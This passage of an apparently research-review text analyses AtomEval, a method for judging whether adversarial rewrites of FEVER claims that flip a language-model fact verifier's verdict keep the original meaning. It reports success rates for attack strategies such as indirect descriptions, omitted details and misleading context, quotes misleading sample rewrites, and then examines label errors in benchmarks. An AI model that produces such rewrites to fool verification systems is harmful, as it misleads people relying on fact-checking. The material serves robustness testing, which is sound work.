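AtomEval first splits both versions of a claim into atomic facts, the smallest statements that can be true or false on their own. Each has a subject, a relation, an object and an optional modifier, such as a date. To do the splitting, the researchers trained a language model on 2,000 annotated claims derived from FEVER. On 500 others, it beat GPT-4, which had an F1 score of 0.67 when given a plain instruction.

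The program then pairs each atom in the rewrite with the most similar atom in the original and compares their four fields. A rewrite fails a yes-or-no gate if any of its atoms matches its counterpart in exactly three fields. With *A(C′)* for the atoms of the rewrite, *sim* for similarity in meaning and *τ* for the threshold above which two fields match, the rewrite fails if:

$$\exists a' \in A(C') : \left|\left\{x \in \{s,r,o,m\} : \text{sim}(x',x) > \tau\right\}\right| = 3$$

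Rewrites that pass can still lose points through four penalties:

| Penalty | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Core distortion | Share of the original atoms missing from the rewrite | 0.3 |
| Conflict | Contradictory pairs of atoms, relative to all atoms in the rewrite | 0.3 |
| Drift | Share of the rewrite's atoms found in neither the original nor the evidence | 0.3 |
| Leakage | Share of the rewrite's atoms taken from the evidence and absent from the original | 0.1 |

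With *H* = 1 for a rewrite that passes the gate and 0 for one that fails, the validity score is:

$$S = H \cdot \max\left(0,\; 1 - 0.3L_{\text{core}} - 0.3L_{\text{conflict}} - 0.3L_{\text{drift}} - 0.1L_{\text{leak}}\right)$$

The valid attack success rate, or VASR, counts a changed verdict only if the rewrite also passes AtomEval's check.

### Two rewrites of the same claim

The researchers published excerpts from Mistral's rewrite of the *Reign Over Me* claim and from one by GPT-4.1. The split below is a reconstruction from those excerpts:

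| Version | Subject | Relation | Object | Modifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | *Reign Over Me* | is | American film | made in 2010 |
| Mistral, first atom | *Reign Over Me* | is | American film | made in 2007 |
| Mistral, second atom | *Reign Over Me* | filmed | – | in 2005 |
| GPT-4.1, first atom | *Reign Over Me* | is | American production | made in 2010 |
| GPT-4.1, second atom | insider reports | surfaced | – | recently |

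The first atom in Mistral's rewrite differs from the original only in the date, so the rewrite fails the gate and scores 0. It does not count as a valid success even if it changes the verdict.

The first atom in GPT-4.1's rewrite matches in all four fields. The second has no close counterpart, so it doesn't trigger the gate, but it counts as drift because it appears in neither the claim nor the evidence. Half of the rewrite's atoms are therefore drift, and the score is 1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. The researchers count this rewrite as valid, but like AdvERSEM's hedged claims, it could be read as a claim about what people reported.

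The gate can pass a rewrite that is further from the original than one it rejects. If Mistral had changed both the date and the type of film, only two fields would match and the rewrite would pass. Only the penalties would then count against it, and the core distortion penalty is at most 0.3, even if the whole original claim is lost.

### Ordinary and valid success rates on FEVER

The researchers attacked a single verifier, Llama 3 8B fine-tuned on FEVER, with rewrites of 400 refuted claims that it had judged correctly. The language models that wrote the attacks, called generators, could see the evidence. Two of the five strategies follow attacks from the FEVER 2.0 contest: CUNLP's indirect descriptions and TMLab's mixtures of facts. The table gives ordinary and valid success rates:

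| Strategy | GPT-4, ordinary | GPT-4, valid | Qwen2.5-32B, ordinary | Qwen2.5-32B, valid | Mistral-7B, ordinary | Mistral-7B, valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed style | 8.16% | 6.25% | 33.75% | 21.75% | 55.79% | 33.50% |
| Indirect description | 6.84% | 5.75% | 45.89% | 23.19% | 51.84% | 24.00% |
| Mixed facts | 2.63% | 2.25% | 18.94% | 12.50% | 16.32% | 11.75% |
| Omitted details | 7.11% | 4.75% | 55.50% | 52.00% | 36.68% | 20.60% |
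| Misleading context | 8.16% | 6.75% | 13.50% | 10.75% | 17.76% | 13.11% |
| Average | 6.58% | 5.15% | 33.52% | 24.04% | 35.68% | 20.59% |

On average, Mistral leads Qwen by 2 points on the ordinary rate and trails it by 3 on the valid rate. But within every strategy, the three generators rank in the same order on both rates, so the reversal depends on giving the strategies equal weight. GPT-4 comes last throughout. It rarely fooled the verifier, but most of its successes were valid. The experiment used only one verifier, so it can't show whether removing invalid rewrites would change a ranking of verifiers.

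The percentages slightly overstate the share of GPT-4's successful rewrites that were invalid. Its ordinary rates match whole numbers of claims out of 380, and its valid rates match whole numbers out of 400. These rates imply 125 successful rewrites, of which 103 were valid, so about 18% were invalid, compared with the 22% suggested by the averages. Only five of the 22 invalid rewrites failed the gate, and the penalties account for the other 17.

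Qwen's 52% for omitted details is the highest valid rate in the table, but it may be far too high. AtomEval accepted 208 of these 222 successful rewrites, yet leaving out a detail can make a false claim true. The paper's example of core distortion shortens a claim about when Tesla was founded to "Tesla was founded", which is true whatever year the original gave. AtomEval penalizes this change but does not fail it at the gate. As with the vague claims in the persuasion study, many of the verifier's changed verdicts could be reasonable.

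### Comparison with human judgement

To check the method, annotators examined 420 rewrites of 100 claims and found 217 rewrites (52%) invalid. The share was about 10% in the persuasion study, whose researchers had already discarded unreliable techniques. Access to the evidence may also have led generators to correct the false claims by accident.

The next table shows what annotators found in the invalid rewrites. Precision is the share of AtomEval's detections that were correct, and recall is the share of the annotators' findings that it detected.

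| Change | Rewrites (estimated) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts copied from the evidence | 139 | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Core fact lost or altered | 72 | 76.9% | 83.3% |
| Unrelated facts added | 58 | 68.9% | 87.5% |
| One field of an atom changed | 46 | 90.8% | 82.3% |
| Contradictory statements | 27 | 66.9% | 61.1% |

Copying from the evidence is the most common change, but it doesn't make a rewrite invalid by itself. One rewrite of the claim that Sarah Hyland is a brand of hot dog correctly calls her an actress and gives her birth date, but it keeps the false claim by saying she is "secretly moonlighting" as a brand of hot dog. A rewrite about the painter Bob Ross departed much further from the original claim, saying he was a CIA operative whose hair was an antenna.

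The counts for the other four kinds of change add up to 203, but there were 217 invalid rewrites. If the estimated counts are right, at least 14 invalid rewrites showed none of these changes, and more did if some rewrites had several. The table also measures detection of each kind of change separately, while VASR depends on how often the final verdict on a rewrite agrees with a person's.

### Similarity and fluency

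Earlier studies often screened rewrites with simpler measures. One is the similarity between the original and the rewrite, calculated here with Sentence-BERT, a network that compares the meanings of sentences. Another is the change in perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text and is a rough guide to fluency.

The researchers argue that such measures miss changes in the facts, such as a single altered date. But ranking the 15 combinations of strategy and generator by average similarity gives an order close to ranking them by the share of successes that AtomEval accepts (ρ ≈ 0.80). For the change in perplexity, ρ is only about −0.2. Some of the agreement with similarity is built in, because AtomEval uses similarity to match fields, and averages can't show whether similarity would catch a particular faulty rewrite. Still, the results don't justify treating similarity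 as useless for comparing attacks.

The researchers acknowledge that they tested only English FEVER claims, that mistakes in splitting claims affect the result, and that AtomEval can miss implicit contradictions and conflicts that take several steps to find. They also attacked only refuted claims. In the persuasion study, most of the new errors with gold evidence were on true claims, and there are no AtomEval results yet on how many of those rewrites were valid.

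### Wrong labels in a test set

AtomEval compares a rewrite with its original, so it can't correct a label that was already wrong. *Mask-to-Correct+* (2026) found that annotators had marked "A U.S. state is Phoenix, Arizona" as true in a dataset derived from FEVER. A perfect paraphrase of this claim would keep the wrong label.

The effect of such errors on a score is easy to calculate for a test with two labels. Let *a* be the verifier's real accuracy and *e* the share of wrong labels, and assume that the verifier's mistakes are unrelated to the label errors. The measured accuracy is:

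$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + (1-2e)\,a$$

If 10% of labels are wrong, a verifier with a real accuracy of 95% scores 86%, one with 60% scores 58%, and one with 30% scores 34%. Such errors shrink the differences between verifiers but don't change their order, as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. If more than half are wrong, better verifiers score lower. This is plausible, since most of the verdict-reversing edits in AdvERSEM's human check had the wrong label.

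The ranking of verifiers can change with far fewer label errors if those errors resemble one verifier's own mistakes. *AtomCite* (2026) reports a case from a related task, checking whether a cited page supports a claim. One system, which received each page only as plain text, rejected nearly half of the supported claims. The automatic labels often contained the same mistake, so this system appeared better than one that used an image of the page. When the systems were scored against human labels, the one that used the image did better. People disagreed with 65.3% of the automatic labels in a sample of one kind of naturally occurring item, but with only 7.2% where the researchers had inserted the errors. Deliberate edits can therefore produce fairly reliable labels when their effect is known in advance.

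Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, looked for faulty labels in 1,749 items from 14 fact-checking benchmarks. Four language models judged every item. Where at least one disagreed with the label and gave reasoning that automatic judges approved, two people checked the item. They found that 6.7% of all items had the wrong label and 9.1% were ambiguous. (The sample was filtered and rebalanced, and the researchers warn against applying these rates to the full benchmarks.)

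MiniCheck, a small model fine-tuned for fact verification, fell from second to fifth among nine models after Seo and colleagues corrected or removed these items. OpenAI's o1 rose from third to second, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed first. The selection may have put MiniCheck at a disadvantage, because it removed ambiguous items on which general-purpose language models had disagreed with the label. The researchers excluded the four models used for the selection from the ranking, but most of the ranked models are also general-purpose language models.

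Label errors also affect VitaminC. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) compared the labels of 160 VitaminC items with the combined verdict of four language models. The two differed on 28 items, and experts judged the label wrong on 13 of these, which is 8.1% of the sample and nearly half of the models' apparent mistakes. The experts reviewed only the disagreements, so they would have missed any wrong label that the models agreed with.

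Across VitaminC and three other datasets, corrected labels raised GPT-4's accuracy from 73% to 83% and moved it from third to first of nine models. DeBERTa, a small model that the researchers had fine-tuned on items from the same datasets, fell from second to eighth as its accuracy dropped from 76% to 73%. The method favours the language models because it can correct a label only where they disagreed with that label. But DeBERTa may also have scored lower because it had learned some of the datasets' mistakes.

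These three studies of label errors show that ordinary levels of error can change the ranking of verifiers with similar scores. None of them tests claims rewritten to mislead a verifier. Label errors are likely to be a bigger problem in the persuasion study's best-of-15 results.

### Wrong labels in training

Wrong labels that distort a test may also teach a verifier wrong verdicts if developers train it on the same kind of rewrite. This is an inference for manipulated claims; Nahum and colleagues come closest to testing it, but they used ordinary items. They had the language models flag training labels that were probably wrong, then either removed those items or reversed their labels before fine-tuning.

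Removing training items or reversing their labels improved performance on corrected test items by up to 4% when the researchers changed only items whose labels conflicted with the models' high-confidence predictions. Doing either at random brought no such gain. At high confidence, reversing labels worked better than removing items, perhaps because it kept the training set at full size. Wrong labels therefore seem to harm a verifier, but the experiment doesn't show how much they affect its robustness.

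A very high score can be a sign that a model has learned a dataset's errors. If 8.1% of VitaminC's labels are wrong, a perfect verifier would score about 92%. After training on VitaminC, Aarnes and Setty's Qwen3-8B scored 98.05% on the dataset's numerical revisions. Those items may have cleaner labels than the rest. If not, the model must have reproduced many wrong labels, which is possible if annotators made the same kinds of mistake in the training and test items. The same model easily learned QuanTemp's doubtful labels for masked numbers.

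Wrong labels don't always cancel the benefit of training on edited claims. Training with AdvERSEM made GPT-4o-mini more accurate on hand-corrected edits, although many of the verdict-reversing training claims probably had the wrong label. Most of the other training labels were probably right, and the model may have learned something useful even from claims whose exact label was wrong. To measure how much the wrong labels reduced accuracy, one could train the same model once on all the rewrites and once on an equal number that people had checked, then test both on hand-corrected claims.
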